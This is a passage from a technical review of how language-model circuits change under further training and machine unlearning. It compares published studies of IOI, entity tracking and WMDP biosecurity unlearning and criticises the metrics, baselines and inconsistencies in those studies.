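Repeating the search on resampled prompts measures how much its results vary when the model hasn't changed. In the example, only the drop below 0.45 needs another explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the connections that most searches select. They also insist on transfer tests, which here means running each model's circuit in the other model. Finding their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit, so repeating the search takes a lot of compute even for small models.

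Repeating unlearning with different seeds shows whether a change is typical of the method. The seed determines the order of the training data and, in RMU, the random target for the forget-set activations. The forget loss is probably responsible if every run weakens the same head, but if the affected heads vary, one run's result is weak evidence about the next. A comparison with a retrained model needs several seeds for that model too, since He and colleagues found different circuit sizes in models that differed only in their seed.

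The copy trained on retain data alone should start from the original weights and use the same number of steps, learning rate and trainable layers as the unlearning run. It shows how much the circuit changes through further training, such as the training that raised Zephyr's Winogrande score in the *CLUE* experiments. In the example, further training accounts for the fall from 0.45 to 0.41, and the forget loss accounts for most of the remaining fall.

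This control works only when the retain loss is cross-entropy. RMU's retain loss and a KL-divergence retain loss both start at zero, so without a forget loss to move the weights, the copy would stay identical to the original. A better control for these methods is a copy that unlearns unrelated text until its weights have moved as far as the unlearned model's. Comparing its circuits with the original's would show how much a circuit changes under any disturbance of that size, whatever the model forgets.

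Ablations need a baseline as well. For each set of heads under study, Xu also removed ten random sets from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, removing five heads selected for continuing sequences such as the days of the week lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Most of the drop therefore came from removing heads in those layers, whichever heads they were. If removing the old circuit does more damage after unlearning than before, the model could just have become more fragile generally, unless removing random heads does no more damage than it did before.

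Researchers who find no change also need to show that their method can detect one. They could disable an attention head that the skill depends on, train the model until its score recovers, and run the same comparison on the retrained model. If the comparison misses this rerouting, it can't rule out rerouting after unlearning.

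## Known circuits under ordinary further training

Researchers have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning far more often than before and after unlearning. The fine-tuning results are relevant to skills retained after unlearning because both methods continue training a model from its existing weights. An unlearning run with a cross-entropy retain loss differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in its added forget loss.

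The comparison breaks down at the forget loss, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely gives a model a reason to weaken a component that a skill relies on. In the two-route example, suppose training has no forget term and asks for a retained answer of strength 1.5 instead of 1. It then minimises

10(a + b − 1.5)² + (a − 1)² + b²

which gives a = 1.24 and b = 0.24. The second route now carries 16% of the output, but the first has grown too. With the forget loss, the first route shrank to 0.656. New heads in a fine-tuned model's circuit may therefore have joined the old ones, while new heads after unlearning may have replaced them.

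Large components also tend to serve many skills. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested six tasks in five models by setting one task's circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on every task. With EAP-IG circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. A second discovery method gave a gap of 5.4 points. A forget loss that weakens whole heads or layers could therefore damage almost any skill, including retained ones, although a training update usually changes a component less than setting it to zero does.

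### Training on other data

A retained skill is one that a model keeps while training on something else. Prakash and colleagues' entity-tracking experiment studies such a skill, since none of their three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B trained on the box questions. Vicuna trained on conversations users had shared. Goat and FLoat trained on arithmetic. Goat used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, while FLoat changed all the weights.

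| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of Llama's 72 heads in that model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Vicuna comes closest to the case of a skill retained after unlearning, because its accuracy barely changed and the heads in the original circuit still reproduce nearly all of that accuracy. In the arithmetic models, those heads alone outperform the full original Llama, so the original circuit improved.

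The circuit has four groups of heads. The first gathers information about the sentence's structure, and the second uses it to detect the position of the right object. The third carries that position to the last token, where the fourth attends to the object and copies its name. Prakash and colleagues found that the groups kept their roles in all three fine-tuned models, and that the extra heads in the larger arithmetic circuits did the same jobs as the old ones. The main improvement was in the fourth group. Copying the third group's outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama also raised its score substantially, so the fourth group may have improved partly because it received clearer positions.

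These tests left every MLP layer in place, so they could not detect a change in those layers. Prakash and colleagues searched for new circuits in Goat and FLoat but not in Vicuna, so a Vicuna circuit might include heads outside the original 72.

The later paper *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also complicates their account by proposing that models use two other mechanisms alongside position. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the queried item and outputs its partner. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer, and works only if the answer appears in the prompt. Prakash and colleagues' tests copied activations between prompts with entirely different objects, so a reflexive pointer copied from one would have matched nothing in the other. Fine-tuning could therefore have changed how much the models relied on such pointers without affecting the test results.

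In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili tested versions of GPT-2 small that had been further trained on general text on the IOI task. The logit difference was 3.55 in the original model, 3.46 in a version trained on Wikipedia articles, 4.5 in one trained on mathematics papers and 5.39 in one trained to follow instructions. In each version they found a circuit that reproduced at least 96.8% of the logit difference.

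The Wikipedia version is also close to the case of a retained skill, because its score hardly changed. But Chhabra and colleagues searched for each version's circuit from scratch and reported only the circuit's score, faithfulness and size. Every version still had a compact IOI circuit, but these figures don't show how many of the original heads it contained.

### Training on the task itself

In their main experiment, Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI prompts for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). At several points, they searched for the circuit again, then ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned model to see how much the new components added. The last column below shows the new circuit's score minus the original circuit's, divided by the new circuit's score.

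| Epochs | Logit difference, whole model | Logit difference, new circuit | Share lost without the new components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 10% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 2% |

The circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model between the first epoch and the last, but the share that depended on new components fell. The figures from Chhabra and colleagues suggest that the old components were responsible for most of the improvement, although self-repair may hide part of the new ones' contribution. The researchers nonetheless count the added components among the main causes.

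Three kinds of change strengthened the circuit, a process that Chhabra and colleagues call amplification:

- Existing heads became better at their jobs. One of the original name movers, head 9 in layer 9, paid less attention to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly.
- Some backup heads became regular name movers. After three epochs, the direct effect of head 10 in layer 10 had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.
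- Negative name movers also grew stronger, although they work against the right answer, and they were still present after 100 epochs.

Rerouting would need a role change like the second one, but here the original name movers also grew stronger. If a forget loss weakened them, the same backup might replace them instead of supplementing them.

Self-repair for head 9 in layer 9 also grew, roughly in line with training time until an abrupt shift. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that amplification created more backups, but they studied only one head and describe the result as preliminary. If further training generally strengthens backups, knocking out an old head will do less damage than before, even in a model that still relies on that head in normal use.

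Chhabra and colleagues also knocked out groups of the original heads and found that the logit difference dropped more in the fine-tuned model than in the original model. They took this as evidence that the heads had become stronger. But the logit difference had more than tripled after three epochs, so one would expect a larger drop even if each group still contributed the same fraction of it.

GPT-2 small could already do this task almost perfectly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that results from tasks a model has already mastered might not apply to tasks it has yet to learn. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on mathematical tasks that it initially did badly on. With one LoRA setting, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 80.5% on addition and subtraction within 300, from 39.8% to 96.3% on multiplication and division,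 and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences.

At each of 11 checkpoints, including the one before fine-tuning, they kept the 5% of connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. They then counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, as a share of the number in the first circuit. Connections changed two to three times as much as components, mostly in the middle layers. On addition and subtraction, the same contrast appeared in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and also when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

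Part of this contrast comes from the counting method. Pythia-1.4B has about 230,000 connections among roughly 400 components, counted by the method that gives GPT-2 small 32,491 connections. A circuit containing 5% of Pythia-1.4B's connections has more than 11,000, and the average component is part of over 50 of them. A component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its connections, so the list of components will look stable even if many of the connections have changed.

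Noise in the search could also explain some of the changes in connections, but the number of changes fell as training went on, which constant noise would not cause. Wang, Hu and colleagues also gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction within 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers received the same number of parameters. The measured changes therefore give some information about where the model learns, even if many individual connections are unreliable.

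The arithmetic study revised the earlier view that fine-tuning mostly adds heads to an existing circuit. The studies disagree less than this suggests, however, because Prakash and colleagues counted heads, and counting components in the arithmetic study also shows a mostly stable circuit.

A model's original circuit can still work after further training changes which parts are identified as the circuit. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used EAP-IG to track its circuit for recalling facts. Over five runs, overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept declining. But the original circuit performed best in the last epochs, when the overlap was lowest. Its performance also fluctuated during training, which the paper links to unstable learning and forgetting. The study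 covers only knowledge during further pretraining on text, and the training was not meant to preserve a separate skill.

### Training against the task

Fine-tuning on wrong answers is closer to using a forget loss, because it trains against components that a skill uses. Chhabra and colleagues changed the IOI prompts in three ways and fine-tuned GPT-2 small on each version.

One version of the training data replaced the right answer with a random name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" when the prompt had mentioned only Mark and Rebecca. After three epochs, the name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the S-inhibition heads were suppressing attention to both names instead of only the repeated one. On a prompt about John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth". This would count as correct under an accuracy score, even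 though the circuit had largely stopped working. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the damage, because "Mary" was only about 1.35 times as probable as a name that never appeared in the prompt. With more training, this preference disappeared too.

In another version, the repeated name was the answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five epochs, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers had switched to promoting the repeated name, and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it. Removing the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. One new head began to copy the repeated name, but most of the change was in the original circuit. Comparing only the lists of heads could have shown high overlap between two circuits that give opposite answers.

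The third version replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a new name, as in "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". Chhabra and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the circuit and left the reason open. One possibility is that no name repeats before the answer in these sentences, so they neither use nor contradict the rule that suppresses repeated names.

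They then retrained the first two damaged models on correct prompts. Both recovered, with circuits that reproduced 95% and 96% of the model's performance. The original heads resumed their roles, some more strongly than before, and the circuits gained a few new components. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. They found the same pattern of strengthening, local damage and recovery on a second task, in which the model must complete a war's end date with a year later than its start.

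The recovery suggests that reusing the old heads can be the easiest way for a model to rebuild a damaged skill, which would make rerouting less likely after unlearning. But the skill recovered after the wrong answers had been removed from the training data, so nothing was still disrupting the old heads. When unlearning trains on both losses together, the forget loss keeps disrupting those heads while the retain loss repairs the damage, so using a different head may be easier. An experiment could test this by mixing correct IOI prompts with a forget task that uses the same name movers, then tracking those heads' direct effects.

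### Changes over a whole pretraining run

Circuits can change during pretraining, which lasts much longer and keeps giving the model text that calls for the skill. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as the days of the week, lost that role late in training just as a head in the last layer took it up. Task performance stayed roughly level throughout.

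To test whether the IOI algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role again at every checkpoint they examined, then scored each step:

step score = (effect of disabling the heads in that role) / (effect of disabling everything that could influence the same target)

For example, the score for the S-inhibition step divides the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers by the influence of all earlier heads. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were stable once the circuit formed, generally above 50% and above 70% for the final step. Since the scores depend on roles and not on particular heads, this is good evidence that different components carried out the same mechanism. But a score just above 50% leaves almost half of the effect to other routes, so another mechanism could work alongside the known one.

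Circuit stability may also depend on the task. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training, although circuits at successive checkpoints generally overlapped more in larger models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, and note that all their models come from one family.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that in OLMo-2-1B, another open model with saved checkpoints, the share of circuit components that recurred across examples of a task was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, then declined. A circuit averaged over many examples may therefore describe individual examples less well as training continues. However, the model's accuracy was around chance for most of the run, so this may not apply to skills that a model has mastered.

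The Pythia name mover head kept its role for about 26 billion tokens of training, and an unlearning run typically uses a tiny fraction of that. Such slow drift is therefore unlikely to explain why a head loses its role during unlearning.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the fine-tuning described so far was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce given text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, often explaining that it keeps the model's outputs closer to the original's.

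Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether preserved circuits might explain it instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions with supervised fine-tuning, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. To find each model's circuit, they learned a mask that selected attention heads that moved the model to a changed question's answer when their activations were replaced with those from that question. The changed questions swapped the answer key, the molecule or the type of task.

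| | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 (51.6% of all heads) | about 265 (46.0%) | about 296 (51.4%) |
| Share of the original circuit's heads that remain | – | 52% | 68% |
| Faithfulness on the new task | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Each model's circuit reproduces its performance on the science questions, so faithfulness does not distinguish the models. Their overlap with the original circuit does differ, but these circuits contain about half of all the heads, so some overlap is expected by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and supervised fine-tuning preserved only 6 percentage points more than that. For reinforcement learning, the margin over chance was about 17 points. A separate count by epoch gives higher overlap after the second epoch, 59.0% for supervised fine-tuning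 and 72.5% for reinforcement learning, with a similar gap between them.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues call a head vulnerable if its mask value is clearly lower after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, original heads dropped out of the circuit in every layer, most often in the middle and late ones. How much the original model relied on a head had little correlation with how much the head changed (−0.125 after supervised fine-tuning, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 after reinforcement learning).

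The evidence on earlier abilities is thin. Rojas Nunez and colleagues list six benchmarks, including MMLU, Winogrande and the coding test HumanEval, and state that reinforcement learning preserved more of these abilities. They publish no scores, so a reader can't tell how large the advantage was or which abilities benefited. They also looked for circuits only on the science questions, the task the model was learning. Their result shows that differences in those circuits and in retained abilities occurred in the same pair of models, but not that either model kept the circuits for its earlier abilities.

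Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so its higher overlap implies that it brought back some of the original heads. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued training can restore a disrupted circuit, which would fit the recovery in GPT-2 small. But their epoch-by-epoch plot shows both methods starting at 100% overlap, which doesn't match that training order. They also don't report the overlap between repeated searches in an unchanged model, so they can't rule out that search noise caused part of the gap.

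### When a circuit survives

Whether a model already has a skill affects whether its circuit stays the same during further training, but doesn't fully determine it. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the stability in earlier studies to the use of tasks that models had already mastered. But Llama-7B answered only 66% of the box questions correctly before arithmetic training raised its score by 16 points, and its heads still kept their roles. A working mechanism may be enough for stability, even if it often fails. *Navigating by Old Maps* found that circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B moved to different components during ordinary fine-tuning, even on tasks the models could already do.

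The relation between the new data and the skill seems to matter more than the number of training epochs. In GPT-2 small, five epochs on prompts that gave the repeated name as the answer reversed the roles of attention heads, whereas 100 epochs on prompts with the correct answer only strengthened those heads. Both runs used the same model, learning rate and number of training examples.

How unlearning affects a retained skill depends on the components it shares with the forgotten skill, as well as on subject matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the 100 strongest connections for addition and subtraction with the 100 strongest for multiplication and division, and found 51 in both lists. Examples used to make such a model forget multiplication would not contradict addition, but a forget loss could still weaken connections that addition relies on. The conversations Vicuna was trained on probably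 did not weaken the entity-tracking heads in this way, so its 97% faithfulness is likely to be too optimistic for a retained skill that shares many components with the forget set.

How much a model's outputs change is a poor guide to how much its circuits change. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that reinforcement learning moved the outputs further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, while preserving more of the original circuit. In the IOI results, the logit difference rose more than sevenfold while the mechanism stayed the same. After three epochs of training on random names, however, the top answer in the published example was still "Mary", even though the heads behind it had stopped copying that name. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* therefore proposes penalizing changes to circuits during training. Such a penalty could supplement a retain loss that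 compares only outputs.

How far training has gone on the new task may be more informative. In the Qwen experiment, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning preserved similar shares of the circuit when accuracy on the science questions was low. The difference was largest at the highest scores, where reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit.

The number of trained parameters has a less consistent effect. In the arithmetic study, IA3, which trains even fewer parameters than LoRA, changed fewer components and connections. But Goat was trained with LoRA and FLoat by changing every weight, both on the same arithmetic data, and the old entity-tracking circuit reproduced almost the same share of each model's accuracy, 89% and 88%.

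## Circuit and attribution comparisons on unlearned models

No published study appears to have extracted a known circuit for a retained task from a model before and after unlearning and compared the two. The closest evidence comes from studies of how models suppress the forgotten material, which usually measure retained behaviour only as a secondary outcome.

The data for a direct test may already exist. For *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues counted the conflicts between the circuits of a forgotten task and a retained one, which requires both circuits to come from the same version of the model. They must therefore have extracted the retained task's circuit after unlearning as well as before. They published the number of conflicts but not how much the retained task's circuit had changed. *CLUE*, by several of the same researchers, does not report this change either.

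### Circuits that move although the model has mastered the task

Most of Chen and colleagues' measurements come from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a target task, usually together with a companion task whose score they wanted to maintain. The 15 datasets ranged from IOI and arithmetic to fact checking. The companion was most often OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. They extracted circuits at 20 points in each of 10 epochs.

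They used the usual activation patching, which corrupts a connection during a run on a normal prompt, but also restored each connection during a run on a corrupted prompt and checked whether the answer recovered. If either of two connections is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. Restoring connections can therefore find backups that corrupting them misses. Circuit distance uses only the effects of corrupting connections, so a backup that takes over still counts as movement.

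The circuits changed in every task. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 500 examples it already answered correctly, drawn from three tasks it did well on. The table compares these tasks with three on which the model scored below 40% before fine-tuning. The distances are in normalised units and can only be usefully compared with each other.

| Task | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Attention distance | MLP distance |
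|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 100% | −2.7 points | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 100% | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Winogrande | 100% | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| True-or-false expressions | below 40% | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | below 40% | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Syntactic agreement | below 40% | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

On examples the model already answered correctly, accuracy could only stay level or fall, and it fell by less than seven points. But the attention circuits moved, on average, about 60% as far as they did on tasks the model was still learning, and the MLP circuits moved almost 90% as far. If these distances reflect real movement, a skill's circuit can change considerably while its score stays near its old level.

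The mastered tasks were still target tasks, so every training step included examples of the skill. A skill retained after unlearning may have no examples in the training data. The distances for mastered tasks show that a circuit can change even while the model scores highly, but they don't estimate how far a retained skill's circuit would move.

Chen and colleagues report that attention components moved further than MLP components throughout training, although their own figures for gendered pronouns show the reverse. They attribute the difference to attention carrying skills, while MLP layers store knowledge in many more weights, which makes that knowledge harder to move. To test this, they compared two skills (copying a pattern and reversing a list) with two sets of factual questions. Attention distances were 1.65 and 1.54 for the skills, and 1.15 and 1.20 for the facts. MLP distances were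 0.84 and 0.74 for the skills, and 0.46 and 0.41 for the facts.

The skills' circuits moved further. But attention also moved more than twice as far as the MLP layers on the factual questions, so this larger shift in attention does not depend on the type of task. Part of it could come from the number of components, because circuit distance is a sum over connections and, by the paper's figures, Mistral-7B has roughly 4,000 attention components but only 64 MLP ones. The paper does not say whether it corrects for this.

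Companion tasks increased the movement. With pattern copying as the target, attention distance rose from 1.43 with no companions to 1.85 with ten, so most of the movement occurred even when there was nothing else to preserve. Sharing components seemed to matter too. In one comparison, with gendered pronouns as the target and five companion tasks, replacing Winogrande with fact checking raised the share of conflicting components from 12.5% to 15.6% and attention distance from 1.56 to 1.67. MLP distance hardly changed. This fits the two-route example, in which sharing creates the pressure to reroute, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence for it.

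### Forgetting biology and forgetting pattern copying

Chen and colleagues made a model forget either the WMDP biosecurity questions or the induction task, in which the model completes a repeated pattern such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". They used OpenBookQA as the task to retain. The figures below are for unrestricted training, in which every weight could change.

| | Forgetting biosecurity | Forgetting induction |
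|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forgotten task | 31.5% | 12.7% |
| Accuracy on OpenBookQA | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Attention distance | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| MLP distance | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Attention stability | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| MLP stability | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Conflicts between the two circuits | 1,055 | 1,233 |

The distances almost certainly describe the forgotten task. The table in the paper does not name the circuit, and a footnote allows circuit discovery on either task. But Chen and colleagues define the distance on the target task's circuit, and they discuss these results as differences between a knowledge circuit and a skill circuit. For a forgotten task, movement is what one would expect. It is not even unusually large, since fine-tuning the model to get better at induction moved the attention circuit by 1.65. (The fine-tuning tables carry a factor of 10⁻⁵ that the unlearning table lacks, presumably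 by oversight.)

It is doubtful that the model retained its skill at OpenBookQA. Chen and colleagues do not give its accuracy before unlearning, but the two runs apparently started from the same model and ended 14 points apart, so at least one of them must have changed the score by 7 points or more. After forgetting induction, the model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Induction heads help with many tasks that involve earlier text, so losing them probably harms performance on multiple-choice questions. Even if the paper had reported distances for the OpenBookQA circuit, those from the induction run would be better evidence about a damaged skill than about a retained one.

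The paper also does not compare the distances with resampling noise, although Chen and colleagues could have computed this baseline from the scores they used to assess stability.

Some of their results suggest that noise contributes to the measured distance. Attention scores were less stable than MLP scores in both unlearning runs, so they would show a larger distance even if the circuit had not changed. Two fine-tuning experiments on induction, each with a single companion task, gave attention distances of 1.65 and 1.45. The difference comes from the choice of companion task or from chance, and it is about half the gap between the two unlearning runs. Another result suggests that noise is not the main cause of the distance. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on IOI with 100,000 examples instead of 500, attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but attention distance fell by only 5%. If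 noise made up most of the distance, the increase in stability should have reduced it more.

The number of conflicts is the only published measure that includes the retained circuit. It was 982 for biosecurity and 1,057 for induction in the original model, and rose by 7% and 17%, respectively, in the unlearned models. *CLUE* reported a fall, but it counts components, while *Navigating by Old Maps* counts the logical conditions in the smallest set that cannot all hold. Neither paper's counts show which of the two circuits changed.

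Chen and colleagues also repeated the unlearning with most components frozen, training only those in the forgotten task's circuit. Even with this restriction, the forgotten task's attention distance grew by 25% in both runs, compared with 34% for biosecurity and 27% for induction when they trained a random set of components of the same size. OpenBookQA accuracy did not track the distance, falling by a point after the model forgot biosecurity and rising by four points after it forgot induction. How far the forgotten circuit moves is therefore a poor guide to how a retained score changes, let alone a retained circuit.

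### Activation shifts outside the forget circuit

Sadhu and colleagues measured changes both inside and outside the forgotten task's circuit, which sounds closer to what a study of retained skills needs. They were evaluating their own unlearning method, MANSU, which finds the five MLP layers that contribute most to answers on hazardous questions and trains only those. Within these layers, it avoids changing the weights that predictions on retained text are most sensitive to. After training, it enlarges each small weight change until it would survive quantization, the rounding developers use to compress a model.

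MANSU was compared with several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model to give answers about the forget set a lower probability than a frozen copy of itself does. LUNAR trains a single MLP matrix so that hazardous questions produce activations like those for questions the model can't answer. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.3% in the original model to 44.3% with NPO, 62.1% with LUNAR and 43.0% with MANSU.

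The measure of change is the activation shift. For a set S of components, it is

shift = average over S of ‖activation after − activation before‖ / ‖activation before‖

A shift of 0.5 means a typical activation moved by half its original length. The table gives the shift for components outside the forget circuit. It also includes two altered versions of MANSU, which Sadhu and colleagues tested to see which parts of the method mattered.

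| Model | MMLU accuracy | Shift outside the forget circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3% | 0 |
| NPO | 56.3% | 0.509 |
| LUNAR | 57.1% | 0.312 |
| MANSU | 57.3% | 0.138 |
| MANSU on five random MLP layers | 47.0% | 0.394 |
| MANSU without protection of sensitive weights | 44.9% | 0.201 |

The first three unlearned models score within one percentage point (four questions) of each other on the 400-question MMLU test, but their shifts outside the forget circuit differ by a factor of almost four. At first sight, this looks like good evidence that models with the same retained score can differ greatly internally.

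But Sadhu and colleagues define the shift on the forget set, so it describes what the other components do while the model processes hazardous questions. Their appendix discusses the metric further but does not add a measurement on retained inputs. RMU could therefore produce a large shift on this measure while barely changing the activations that produce any retained answer.

Results from the altered versions of MANSU confirm that the measure predicts retained performance poorly. When sensitive weights were not protected, the shift was less than half of NPO's, yet MMLU accuracy was 11 points lower. Applying the same formula to MMLU questions would be more informative, preferably with the circuit of a retained task as S.

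Part of the answer for MANSU follows from its design. The lowest layer it trains is layer 14, counting from zero, and it does not change any attention weights. The first 14 of the model's 32 layers therefore compute exactly what they did before unlearning on any text, so any part of a retained circuit in those layers is unchanged. In the later layers, attention heads keep their weights but receive changed inputs.

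With 30 training steps at a learning rate of one millionth, a weight would typically move by at most 0.00003. A change must be at least about 0.00084 to survive quantization, so the final step, which enlarges the weight changes, would multiply most of them by 28 or more. No training follows this step, so if retained skills survive it, any compensation for the enlargement must be self-repair rather than rerouting learned in training.

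The figures come from a preprint by the method's own developers, and several of them are hard to reconcile:

- One table gives the MMLU accuracy of another method, SimNPO, after biosecurity unlearning as 29.5%, while another gives 55.3%.
- For five of the methods, the activation shift inside the forget circuit equals CAD to three decimal places in all 40 published cases. Sadhu and colleagues say that the two track each other when a method changes the whole circuit. But one compares activations and the other compares attribution scores, so exact agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.
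- Leaving out the final enlargement should keep a model closer to the original. In the published comparison, MMLU accuracy without it is 47.1%, 10 points lower than with it.

MMLU is also not fully independent of MANSU's training, because MANSU's retain loss uses other MMLU questions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, NPO scored 52.8%, LUNAR 54.4% and MANSU 55.1%, against 56.0% for the original model. Scores fell much more on material close to the unlearning target. On a split of the biosecurity benchmark that the study labels "retain", accuracy with MANSU fell from 76.3% to 52.3%, so those questions are not a useful example of a retained skill.

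### Right answers that depend on different words

Another way to compare two models is to ask which words in the prompt their answers depend on. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called unPact, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It deletes one token of the prompt at a time and computes

contribution of a token = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the token)

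For an answer of several tokens, the log-probability is the average over those tokens. The key tokens are those with the largest positive contributions. In one published example, the question is how much data a group stole from a Russian weapons maker. The model answers "100 gigabytes" both before and after unlearning, and "data" is a key token both times.

Zhang and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, targeting news articles, the Harry Potter books and the WMDP biosecurity material. For questions the original model had answered correctly, they checked how often the unlearned model kept similar key tokens, which they call a correct focus.

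| Material to forget | Same focus when the answer stayed right | Same focus when the answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP biosecurity | 24.3% | 18.0% |

They emphasise the lower figures for wrong answers and conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus. The answers that stayed right are more relevant to rerouting. The key tokens changed in about 30% of those cases for news, half for the books and three quarters for WMDP. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an unlearned model often gives the same right answer for different reasons.

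All of these questions are about the forget set, however, so the model was trained directly against those answers. Skills outside the unlearning target would be under less pressure and should change less. The WMDP figure is especially unreliable because a model that had forgotten everything would still guess about a quarter of the four-option questions correctly, and there is no reason to expect a lucky guess to depend on the original key tokens. Many such guesses would explain the small gap between right and wrong answers on WMDP.

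The comparison also lacks a baseline. Key tokens might change almost as often after brief training on harmless text, or when the question is reworded. Because the percentages depend on the chosen similarity threshold, they are more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute rates.

Zhang and colleagues compared cross-entropy and KL divergence as retain losses, combining each with two forget losses, gradient ascent and NPO. On questions that the model still answered correctly, KL preserved the focus better in four of the six comparisons, as one might expect of the stricter loss. The largest gain was on the Harry Potter books with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget texts less probable. There, the focus stayed the same in 66.7% of cases with KL and 38.1% with cross-entropy. With NPO, cross-entropy did better on news (81.1% against 74.4%) and slightly better on WMDP.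 The retain loss was applied to different texts from those in the questions, so any effect was indirect.

Deleting tokens from a prompt gives better evidence that a computation changed than that it stayed the same. If the original and unlearned models depend on different words for an answer, they respond differently to the shortened prompts, so something inside them must differ. But models that depend on the same words may still process them with different heads or algorithms. In the GPT-2 small example, deleting tokens would identify the same key tokens whether a name mover head or its replacement produced the answer.

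Zhang and colleagues also examined excessive unlearning, where the model produces nonsense on any question. In their example, no token of the prompt mattered to the output any more. They suggest that the forget loss penalises every token in the forget texts, including common words such as "when" and "get" that other tasks need. This could damage skills unrelated to the unlearning target, but a single example prompt is weak evidence for this, and a collapsed model has no retained skills to compare.

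### Unrelated questions and the last layers

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, restored internal parts of unlearned models and also tested questions unrelated to the forgotten material, but they did not combine the two. Their patching experiment treats each MLP layer as a memory whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

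The value vectors v are fixed weights, and Hong and colleagues regard them as where the model stores facts. The coefficients m depend on the prompt and determine how much of each value vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

They made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each, using two methods. While the unlearned model answered questions about a concept, they restored one part of the original model in five neighbouring layers at a time. They scored each restoration by

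recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3 in one model and more than 0.4 in the other. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers gave at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave over 0.9 at best. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve the concepts and left the stored facts in place.

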